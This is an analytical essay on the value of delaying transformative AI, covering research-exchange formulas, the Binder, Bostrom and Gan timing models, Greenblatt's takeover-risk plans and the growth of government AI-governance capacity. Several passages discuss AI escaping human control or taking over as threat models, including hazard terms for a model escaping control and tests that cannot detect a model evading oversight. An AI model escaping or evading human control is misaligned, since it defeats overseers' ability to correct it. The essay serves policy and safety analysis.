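# What extra time before transformative AI is worth beyond alignment research

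## What does it mean to price a year in alignment researchers?

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how the technology might develop, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) expected superhuman AI to have effects on that scale within a decade. Researchers call the time left until transformative AI arrives the timeline. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than the people who check them. Many alignment researchers think that a transformative system built before that work succeeds could escape human control and even cause human extinction. They therefore track how much time is left and how many people are working on the problem.

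Forecasts of the first quantity shortened sharply during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In November, the same group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly an AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. Its biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Mowshowitz (2026),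 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These milestones are not quite transformative AI, since a superhuman researcher inside one company has not yet changed society, but most of these forecasters expect transformative AI to follow quickly.

Many things that people do about AI risk change both the number of alignment researchers and the time left before transformative AI, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose a charity runs a course on the dangers of advanced AI for machine-learning engineers. Some students take up alignment research, but others are impressed by the technology and go on to build it, which brings transformative AI closer. Whether the course does any good depends on how many extra researchers would make up for the lost time. The charity can compare the two using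 a common unit such as the researcher-equivalent, which is the contribution of one typical alignment researcher. The exchange rate is the number of added alignment researchers that someone judges as valuable as one more year before transformative AI.

### The simplest exchange rate

Let N be the number of alignment researchers and T the number of years left. If T grows by one year and nobody joins or leaves, the field gains N researcher-years of work. If instead n recruits join today and stay to the end, the field gains nT researcher-years. The two gains are equal when

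nT = N, or n = N/T.

With N = 1,000 and T = 4, a year is worth 250 recruits, and a month is worth about 21. A course that added 20 alignment researchers and brought transformative AI one month closer would roughly break even.

Those inputs are illustrative, but N = 1,000 is not far off. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, based on estimated staff numbers at organisations known for such work. The figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. Only the technical group belongs in N, so 1,000 looks high. But the count misses researchers at universities and companies who do not describe their work as safety, along with many Chinese groups, and the technical group had been growing at about 21% a year. Research fellowship programmes expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, though not all of them will necessarily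 find jobs in the field.

T is much harder to estimate, and the result is just as sensitive to it. With the same 1,000 researchers and ten years left, an extra year is worth 100 recruits. With one year left, it is worth 1,000, the size of the whole field, because a recruit who joins then can contribute only one year of work. A forecaster who cuts the timeline from four years to two doubles the number of recruits a year is worth, even if they have learned nothing new about alignment.

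The formula also holds N fixed for the whole period. If a field of 1,000 keeps growing at 21% a year, about 2,140 people will be at work when the extra year comes, and that year will be equivalent to about 540 recruits instead of 250. This estimate assumes that today's recruits don't bring in more people themselves, which field-builders disagree about. Like the formula, it also assumes that a recruit is as good as the average existing researcher, that researchers' efforts add together, and that no part of the work has to wait for another.

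### Work that more people cannot speed up

By this arithmetic, 1,000 people working for four years accomplish as much as 4,000 people working for one. Some alignment researchers think that is badly wrong, partly because a person with the vision to open a promising line of research usually does so instead of joining someone else's. Assistants and like-minded colleagues can speed that person up, perhaps by a factor of two. But if every line of research took thirty years to succeed, adding more lines would not bring a solution any sooner.

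That picture is deliberately crude. Some lines of research take less time than others, and a newcomer may happen on a short one. If a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, the best of a hundred attempts will also tend to be much better than the best of ten. So adding people helps, but it can't shorten the minimum time each attempt needs.

The other difficulty is that some research has to happen in sequence. A thousand people can run a thousand experiments at once to observe how existing models behave, but theoretical work is hard to divide. Someone may need years to find the right concepts, and in mathematics and physics it has sometimes taken a new generation, taught a flawed first version of a theory, to see what was wrong with it.

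Suppose that solving alignment takes 3,000 researcher-years of divisible work, plus one line of theory that needs five years however many people join it. A field of 1,000 researchers with four years left would finish the divisible work a year early and the theory a year late. No number of recruits would fix this, but one more year would, so the exchange rate has no finite value. Now suppose that the theory needs only three years and the divisible work 5,000 researcher-years. The field falls short by 1,000 researcher-years, which either 250 recruits or one extra year would supply, so N/T is exactly right.

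It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. The argument for a long chain of sequential work rests mainly on analogy with the history of other sciences, and nobody seems to have estimated how much alignment research must be done in sequence. That share may also be changing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats useful research effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Teams of AI agents are an example of such technology, because a well-coordinated team lets a single project use more computing power at once. Calendar time loses some of its special value if agents can divide up theoretical work as readily as experiments, but theory becomes even more of a bottleneck if they can only speed up the experiments.

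### The 2022 argument over "buying time"

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used this kind of reasoning to give career advice. They estimated that about a fifth of alignment researchers were then working to delay advanced AI or to make AI companies more careful with it, and they thought the share should be about half. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, ranked three kinds of work highest: talking to the researchers who build advanced AI, demonstrating alignment failures in real models, and holding events that bring those researchers together with alignment researchers.

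The main argument for working to delay AI is that a delay gives every alignment researcher more time. If the field has 300 researchers, someone who spends a year on this work needs to delay AI by only 1/300 of a year, a little over a day, to match the researcher-year they would have added by doing research themselves. A rough calculation by Larsen and colleagues suggested that one hour spent on delaying AI would add between 1.5 and 5 quality-adjusted hours of research.

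They also gave reasons to value a year above N/T, arguing that alignment research is heavy-tailed and that the best researchers may be worth more than 50 to 100 median ones. A recruit is usually closer to the median, while a delay gives the best people more time. A field of 1,000 in which ten people are each worth fifty typical researchers contains 1,490 researcher-equivalents, so with four years left a year is worth about 370 typical recruits instead of 250.

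The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. If a company has nearly finished a dangerous system and stops because a test reveals the danger, the extra time comes at the end, when the field is largest and knows most, and when it can study the actual system and use AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research with such assistants might be worth five to ten times a year of research in 2022. That would raise the 250 to between 1,250 and 2,500, provided that the recruits did all their work without assistants. That condition no longer holds in late 2026, because AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies. A recruit who joins now gets part of the same benefit, so the multiple should be smaller.

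Linch, commenting on the version that Akash (2022) posted as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, objected that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to advance AI capabilities. On this naive estimate, buying time is a hundred times less efficient than research, so it makes sense only for someone a hundred times better at it.

Other estimates of the ratio varied. One reply counted only people at the frontier of each field and got 30 against 3,000, again 100 to one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives 300 safety researchers and at least 100,000 researchers in machine learning as a whole, or about 300 to one. It also counts about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of about 400 at the company, or under 60 to one.

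Another reply to Linch held that the size of the opposition cancels out, since it lowers the chance of success for research and delay alike. On this view, the remaining difference is that delay becomes more valuable as the alignment field grows, whereas each additional researcher probably adds less than the one before. The answer was that research and delay face different opposition. AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap method of alignment, but resistance to stopping AI development grows with the number of people whose living depends on it.

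The two sides were using the same arithmetic. If progress is proportional to headcount, taking one of 30,000 capabilities researchers off the job for a year delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year. That delay gives 300 alignment researchers a total of one hundredth of a researcher-year, whereas doing the research directly contributes a full researcher-year, which is where Linch's factor of a hundred comes from. To match a year of direct research, someone trying to delay AI must offset a year's work by a hundred capabilities researchers. Persuading engineers one at a time will not achieve that, but a test that stops a release, or a company-wide policy against publishing new methods, might. Linch's ratio therefore concerns how hard it is to gain a year, while N/T concerns how much that year is worth.

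Larsen and colleagues assumed 300 researchers and 5 to 15 years until AGI, meaning AI at roughly human level in every area, which makes an extra year worth 20 to 60 recruits. That figure has since risen to 300, with 600 researchers and two years left.

A commenter called habryka was harsher, and doubted that most of this work would delay anything. Telling people how powerful AI is going to be makes many of them want to help build it, habryka argued, and a community that turns to advocacy will be tempted to exaggerate. Habryka thought a few able people should try to buy time, but that sending thousands to do it would make matters worse. Larsen and colleagues had also warned of serious risks, including that slowing the more cautious companies could let a less careful one get ahead, which Larsen considered the strongest argument against the whole idea. This worry doesn't change what a year would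 be worth if everyone slowed down, but it is a good reason not to assume that an attempt to gain a year will succeed.

### What the formula leaves out

Another commenter, TW123, objected to treating research as the point of gaining extra time. TW123 argued that coordination among AI companies should also count as a main benefit, because it might determine whether they adopt any alignment method at all. Mau, in the same discussion, thought readers were overlooking governments. For instance, antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to be careful, and governments could change it. Larsen and colleagues mentioned better coordination and weaker racing pressure, but as side benefits, and said they had little experience with interventions involving government.

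N/T leaves out such benefits entirely because it values a year only through research. If N is zero, an extra year is worth nothing, however much legislators, diplomats and security engineers might have done with it. The formula therefore sets the year multiplier (the total risk reduction from an extra year divided by the part that comes from alignment research) to exactly one.

More time changes a good deal besides the amount of research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a world in which AI research becomes fully automated only by 2045. AI has by then probably been part of the economy and of daily life for a while, and people concerned with safety have had twenty more years to work out a strategy and gather resources. China is also as likely as the United States to be in front, and good uses for the money may be scarce, so not every change is plainly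 a gain. The gains that N/T omits fall under five headings, and none of them comes automatically with the passing of a year:

- Governments can hire technical staff and acquire the powers and tools to test AI systems, regulate them and, if necessary, stop them.
- Voters and officials can learn what AI does and what could go wrong with it.
- Workplaces, public services and the people who defend computer networks can adjust to one generation of AI before a stronger one arrives.
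- Countries can negotiate limits on dangerous development and find ways to check that others respect them.
- AI companies and chipmakers can make models harder to steal and advanced chips harder to smuggle.

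## What do existing models count as the benefit of waiting?

The formula N/T is only a rule of thumb. Economists and philosophers have built more careful models of when to develop or launch dangerous AI, but these mostly omit the same laws, treaties and security measures that the formula does. In every such model, waiting can help only through some quantity that changes over time. In the models built specifically for AI timing, that quantity is safety progress, represented by a single rate or a single stock.

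### When to stop waiting

The simplest of these models is Damon Binder's, from 2021. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises it as weighing the one-off danger of launching a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) against the danger that builds up while humanity goes without one. In the model, a successful launch protects humanity from every other threat, and a failed one causes extinction.

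Let p be the probability that a superintelligence launched today would be aligned, and let δ be the chance per year that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. The chance of a good outcome is p multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch. Each year of waiting raises p but cuts the chance of surviving by the fraction δ. So waiting helps as long as

(yearly increase in p) / p > δ,

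and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal.

Suppose that the risk of a failed launch, 1 − p, shrinks at a constant proportional rate r. The left side is then r(1 − p)/p, and setting it equal to δ gives the highest risk worth accepting:

1 − p = δ/(r + δ).

If the risk of a failed launch falls by a tenth every year and the background danger is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch once the launch risk is down to about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years. The first year of waiting is worth nearly five percentage points, because it cuts the launch risk from 50% to 45% while the background danger offsets only about a twentieth of a point.

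Binder's condition doesn't specify why p rises. A treaty that made every company use the best available alignment method would raise it, just as a research breakthrough would. Preparation could also lower δ, on the other side of the inequality. If governments made pandemics and wars half as likely to destroy humanity, the acceptable risk would fall by half and the best launch date would be six or seven years later. But the usual version of the calculation holds δ constant and gives p a single rate of improvement, which most readers will take to mean alignment research. It also ends with alignment, so it omits any problem that remains after a successful launch.

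### Counting the people who die in the meantime

Bostrom asks a similar question, considering only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If aligned superintelligence cured ageing, their risk of dying might fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stay there, which would give them about 1,400 years. Someone who cared only about life expectancy would therefore choose launching now over never launching, even with a 97% chance that the launch killed everyone.

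Given a choice of dates, the same person would usually wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of a catastrophic launch today, and r the rate at which that risk shrinks. Life expectancy is greatest if the launch comes after

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth every year, the answer is 9.4 years. Bostrom's results for other cases include these:

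| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress usually makes it pointless.

After 9.4 years, the risk in the 50% case is still about 19%, far above the 1% that Binder's condition allows with the same rate of safety progress. The two formulas are nearly identical, but one uses an individual's chance of dying in a given year, 2.5%, and the other uses humanity's chance of going extinct, 0.1% in the earlier example. This difference accounts for almost all of the disagreement. Critics of the paper object that existing people also care whether their children and humanity survive, which a count of their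 own life-years leaves out. Bostrom presents the paper's stance as one consideration among several and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

Bostrom writes that a delay would allow "further alignment research (and other precautions)" to reduce the risk, but his model has a single rate of safety progress, with no separate term for the precautions. Whoever chooses the rate decides whether it includes them.

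That choice can matter a good deal. Suppose research alone cuts the risk by 10% a year, and better security, regulation and other precautions raise the total to 15%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year then removes 7.5 percentage points instead of 5, a year multiplier of 1.5. But the best delay gets slightly shorter, falling from 9.4 years to 8.3, because the risk reaches an acceptable level sooner. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay grows from 8 months to 2.7 years. Someone who leaves out the other precautions will therefore undervalue a year in both cases, but will recommend too long a wait when the risk starts at 50% and too short a wait when it starts at 20%.

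Bostrom also lets the rate of progress change over time. Like Larsen and colleagues, he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to work with, but he also expects it to slow again as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI is available, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that.

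In one version of Bostrom's calculation, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls to 39% by the time AGI becomes available. It drops to 27% in under four months and to 20% a year later, when launching becomes the best choice. This version discounts future years by 3% annually, assumes that life after AGI is twice as good, and gives extra years of life diminishing value. For many starting risks and scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

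If the decision-maker could also bring AGI forward, the best choice in this scenario would be to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%. The five years before AGI account for that six-point difference, but in the model, that reduction is too small to justify the ordinary deaths in those years.

The missing precautions matter most here. Progress surges after AGI arrives because researchers can study the actual system, but having the system helps a legislature much less. The build time of a treaty or a new regulator, from the decision to start until it works, may well be longer than a pause of 1.3 years. For institutions to play any part during that pause, much of their preparation has to happen in the years that the model's schedule would leave out.

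In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, so waiting yields information as well as safety. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. In the same five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. But Bostrom notes that the benefit depends on decision-makers being willing and able to act on the results, which the calculation assumes. In practice, this depends on who has the authority to stop a launch and whether they understand the tests. The calculations also leave out the many ways a pause could backfire, which Bostrom warns about elsewhere in the paper.

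### Safety knowledge as a stock

The most detailed of these models is also the newest. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a company that divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, research on stronger AI, and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At any moment its hazard, the chance per month that it happens now, is

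[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the company's best model, and speed is how fast F is rising. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard. It builds up each month the company spends at a given level of capability, because a model has more chances to escape control the longer it is in use. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of each advance to a level nobody has experience with. Slower progress increases the total state hazard but doesn't change the total step hazard.

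S is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects against every later model. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards. Time is meant to reduce risk by letting safety research increase S.

The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months. Gan treats these figures as a scenario and notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower.

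Gan also needed a figure for how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project had guessed that a "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that this regime is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research keeps its usual 5% of computing power and computing power does not grow. For the two to be equivalent, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

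The estimate of research productivity is therefore based on a guess about a form of regulation. Some of the benefit of that regulation would presumably come from assessors refusing to approve a dangerous plan, or from companies behaving better because someone is checking, but the model counts all of it as safety knowledge. Anyone who added a separate benefit for regulation to Gan's 8.3% would be counting part of that benefit twice.

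The value of a month's pause is the new knowledge it produces multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the state hazard during that month. Gan identifies this as Binder and Bostrom's condition. At the start of the 18 months, knowledge grows by 0.086 a month and the total hazard ahead is 1.386, so a month's pause reduces that total by about 0.12, while waiting adds very little hazard. With research at its usual rate, the value of a pause falls steadily and turns negative just before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. These figures assume that the company resumes development at the pace it would have had without the pause.

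In this model, the productivity of safety research therefore limits what a regulator can promise. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep monthly hazard below about 5% and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Staying under the hazard limit requires enough safety knowledge to cut the final model's state hazard by a factor of about 57. Gaining that knowledge takes at least 17 months at the assumed productivity, even if all computing power goes to safety research. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises within the 30 months available.

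Gan also considers what happens if safety research produces nothing. One of several 2026 proposals for pacing AI, which means limiting the speed of frontier development without necessarily halting it, would reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. Gan's version of these "compute floors" leaves 7.7% of computing power for research on stronger AI, compared with 50% at full speed, and stretches the 18 months to 30. If the safety research is useless, the floors raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to just over 80%, because the company takes the same steps but spends longer at each level of danger.

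The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends partly on the assumption that the hazards h and k depend only on capability. An AI system of a given capability is therefore as dangerous in month 30 as it would have been in month 18. This excludes the possibility that regulators learn how to inspect the system, or that the people who run power grids and hospitals patch the weaknesses it could exploit. Gan allows half of the usual growth in safety knowledge to come without dedicated computing power, for example from studying models already in use, but this half also disappears when the productivity of research is zero.

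Suppose instead that efforts outside the company reduced both hazards by a fixed percentage every month, whether or not the company slowed down. With this one change to Gan's equations, a reduction of about 1.5% a month, or 17% a year, would cancel the 5.4 points. That is less than a fifth of the rate Gan assumes for safety research. Nobody knows whether outside efforts can reduce the hazards that fast, and a superhuman AI might get around most of the resulting protections. Still, the sign of the result depends on this fairly small rate, which the model sets to zero.

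Computing power also grows with time in Gan's model. If the company stops all development for the first 12 months, it later has more computing power and spends less time in each of the most dangerous stages. This lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when safety research is useless. The result requires step hazard to rise only in proportion to speed. If fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, which is a common worry about pauses, going through these stages faster could do more harm than good.

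### Societies that learn and societies that grow richer

Economists who study dangerous technologies have counted other benefits. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reviews several of their models. In a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns about a technology's harms over time, so gradual adoption makes sense. Waiting can therefore help even without alignment research, as long as someone uses what is learned to decide how fast to proceed.

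The value of waiting depends heavily on how people learn. If they learn mainly by using a technology, as in a 2025 model by Gans, faster adoption is generally better because a society that waits learns little. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow a company to learn both by waiting and by doing. They derive a speed limit that adapts to what the company has learned, and Gan reports that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about the dangers. The public probably learns about AI in both ways. People learn more from a year of living with today's systems than from a year in which those systems stay inside a laboratory.

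In other models, the benefit of waiting comes from growing wealth. As people get richer, another holiday or a bigger house adds less to their lives, while staying alive remains just as valuable. In Jones's 2016 model, this can justify shifting research from raising consumption to saving lives. Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk and argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. According to Bostrom's summary, faster growth can then make long-run survival more likely even if it raises the danger in the short run.

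Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) extend this argument by separating risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress. They show that faster technological development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is not safe. On this view, humanity should try to get through the dangerous period quickly, with policy that spends more on safety as society grows richer.

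These models include non-research preparation, meaning everything other than alignment research that can make the arrival of transformative AI safer. But they tie it to wealth and technology, so an extra year seems to add little. An economy growing at 2% a year is only 2% richer after that year, and if a pause also stops growth, society gains no preparation through wealth or technology. A year looks more valuable if preparation depends on how much time has passed. Negotiating a treaty can take three years whether the countries involved are rich or poor, and extra money can speed up the training of inspectors only so far.

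Jones's 2024 model of AI includes no benefit from waiting. A planner chooses how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and the planner will accept far more total risk if the AI also saves lives. Safety does not improve while the planner waits, so the model can be used to estimate how much risk the growth is worth, but not the value of another year of preparation.

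### Greenblatt's plans

A reader who wants a simpler estimate might turn to Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which describes several possible worlds and estimates the risk of an AI takeover in them:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capability.
- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
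- In Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead, the two to nine months by which it is ahead of its rivals, on reducing the risk.
- In Plan D, a small team inside the company has to manage with limited computing power and little support from its leaders.
- Plan E is the name for a world in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Dividing the 68-point difference by ten years gives about seven points a year, but that average isn't necessarily what an extra year is worth.

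That would be a mistake, because the plans differ in more than time. A world that could agree on Plan A would also invest heavily in safety, and its governments would presumably take warnings seriously and enforce the rules. Political will produces the extra years and determines how well people use them. If the world of Plan E got ten more years by accident, for instance because a key technical problem turned out harder than expected, most of that time might be wasted. If the world of Plan A got only five years instead of ten, it might keep much of its advantage.

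Estimating the value of a year would require comparing two worlds with the same political will but different amounts of time. Greenblatt's figures don't allow this comparison. They were meant to support the advice to concentrate on Plans C and D, which puts much of the responsibility on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

The plans show why the value of time is hard to separate from the value of preparation. Governments that understand the danger are more likely to act to delay transformative AI, and some of that understanding may take time to develop. If so, an extra year now is valuable partly because it makes further years more likely. A model with one fixed rate of safety progress cannot represent this benefit.

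### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

There is a reasonable case for counting only alignment research. If humanity fails to align superintelligence, good laws and secure data centres may not save it. If it succeeds, it will have AI that is far better than any human at drafting treaties and finding security holes. The outcome depends on alignment in both cases, so it makes sense to spend extra time on alignment research and leave other work for later.

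The timing models contain a version of this argument. Binder's model counts any aligned superintelligence as a win. Gan's main scenario stops counting danger once AI dominates the top human experts. One possible reason is that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject this "all or nothing" view. They agree that aligned superintelligence could solve some of humanity's problems, but argue that others will arrive before it does. AI that can replace human researchers might compress a century of technological progress, possibly including new weapons, into a decade, while people and institutions would not speed up to match. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24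 hours would probably have been much riskier. AI advisers could help with such decisions, but humans would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some opportunities close early, partly because of time lags. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. Even if an AI had read the data in minutes, the meeting would have been no earlier unless someone had changed the rule beforehand.

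Another reason is that people find it easier to agree on fair rules before they know who will benefit. Two countries that both fear losing the race to superintelligence might promise to share its benefits. Once one has won, it has much less reason to make that promise. Early decisions, such as what rights digital minds should have, also set precedents that later generations may find hard to undo.

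The most serious problem for the deferral argument is that an aligned AI is aligned with a particular person or group. MacAskill and Moorhouse count the risk of a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the challenges that alignment would leave unsolved. A perfectly obedient system would help a would-be dictator as readily as it would help a legislature. Institutions that could prevent such a takeover have to be in place while other people still have the power to insist on them.

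The argument for deferral also applies less well to security and regulation, because much of that work is meant to increase the chance of reaching aligned superintelligence in the first place, for example by preventing the theft of a half-finished system or stopping a company from releasing one that has failed its tests. Nobody can leave those tasks to an AI that does not exist yet. The argument applies best to problems that arise after alignment succeeds, if the people in charge still want to solve them and there is time to do so.

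Where those conditions hold, postponing the work may well be right. Detailed rules for dividing resources in space, written today by people who know little about the technology involved, could prove useless, and better advisers might later produce a good set in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think early work on such rules is worthwhile, partly because of the precedents it would set. They argue that some problems cannot wait, but they don't say how much of the risk those problems account for or how much another year would reduce it.

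## How much does government capacity to regulate AI grow in a year?

Governance capacity is a government's ability to understand, test, regulate and, if necessary, stop AI systems. It doesn't grow at a steady rate. In a good year, a government has hired a few dozen specialists or turned a disclosure bill into law. Detailed binding rules have taken more than four years, and the main US testing body probably weakened during 2026.

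Several parts of capacity can be counted separately:

- Legal powers are the laws in force that let officials demand information from AI companies or forbid a release.
- Expert staff are the people who know enough to test a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.
- Testing ability depends on how many frontier models those people examine before release, and for how many kinds of danger.
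- Incident reporting works once companies know which failures they must report, to whom and how soon.
- Enforcement shows up as fines, or as releases that a regulator has stopped.

### From decision to working rule

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had barely considered. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its obligations took effect in stages, with bans on a few practices from February 2025 and duties for makers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could fine those makers only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

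The wait is longer for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must manage risks and allow human oversight, but the Act leaves the details to technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving most high-risk obligations from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. On that schedule, the build time would be more than six and a half years.

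One of those years could still add a good deal of regulatory capacity. In the twelve months after the Act came into force, makers of general-purpose models went from having no duties under it to having a Code of Practice. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the Code calls for each company to write down its safety measures and report on how each model complies, sometimes directly to the European AI Office. The missing standards were still not ready at the end of those twelve months.

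The United States has had similar trouble with cyberattack reporting. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The requirement takes effect only once the government's cybersecurity agency issues a rule defining a reportable incident. The agency published a draft in 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, reports that there was still no settled definition in June 2026, four years after the law passed.

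Khan expects the same dispute over AI. Several proposals would make companies report "critical safety incidents", and their usefulness depends on what counts as one. Officials will receive almost no reports if the definition is too narrow, and more trivial ones than they can handle if it is too broad. An extra year helps only if somebody uses it to settle the definition.

Governments can regulate much faster when companies already do most of what the law will require. California's legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. The leading companies had already been publishing their safety procedures voluntarily, so legislators could copy an existing practice.

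President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the newest US arrangement for testing AI models. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

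On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear in October which models the framework covered. The administration then declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

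The agencies could work this quickly because the arrangement is formally voluntary for companies. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed it unless a statute authorized it. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so it would not detect a model that could evade human control or help design a biological weapon.

NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that it has more value, because a mandatory regime would need a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the government now has to build one. That is a real gain if the benchmark is good, but outsiders can't check it while it remains secret. The 60 days produced a possible foundation for regulation, but most of the four to seven years that other rules needed may still remain.

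### What two governments built in three years

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, to test advanced models and advise on their dangers. Both have since changed names. Their records show how little the passing of time guarantees:

| Year | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Grows out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million | Announced in November |
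| 2024 | More than 30 technical staff by May | Up to $10 million; Anthropic and OpenAI agree to pre-release tests |
| 2025 | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year; more than 30 models tested since 2023 | New name and a narrower focus on national security |
| 2026 | Still about eight to ten times the US budget | $10 million; more companies offer models; two directors leave |

The British institute took on its first 30 or so specialists in about a year and roughly 70 more in the next. Winter and Bullock note that two successive governments, from different parties, made hiring researchers from the leading AI companies one of the institute's performance targets. That continuity probably mattered as much as the funding. But the institute still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to block a model's release, so the extra staff have increased its knowledge much more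 than its authority.

The American centre has gained access to companies' models, but its budget has barely changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have provided models for testing since 2024, and many other leading companies have since agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put the centre's budget at $10 million in November, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, even though most of the leading companies are American.

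In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the centre had yet another name, no permanent leader and an informal instruction to report to the White House. It had also stopped publishing its research. Some of its testers may be as good as ever, but a year of their work is worth less to legislators and the public if nobody outside the government can read it.

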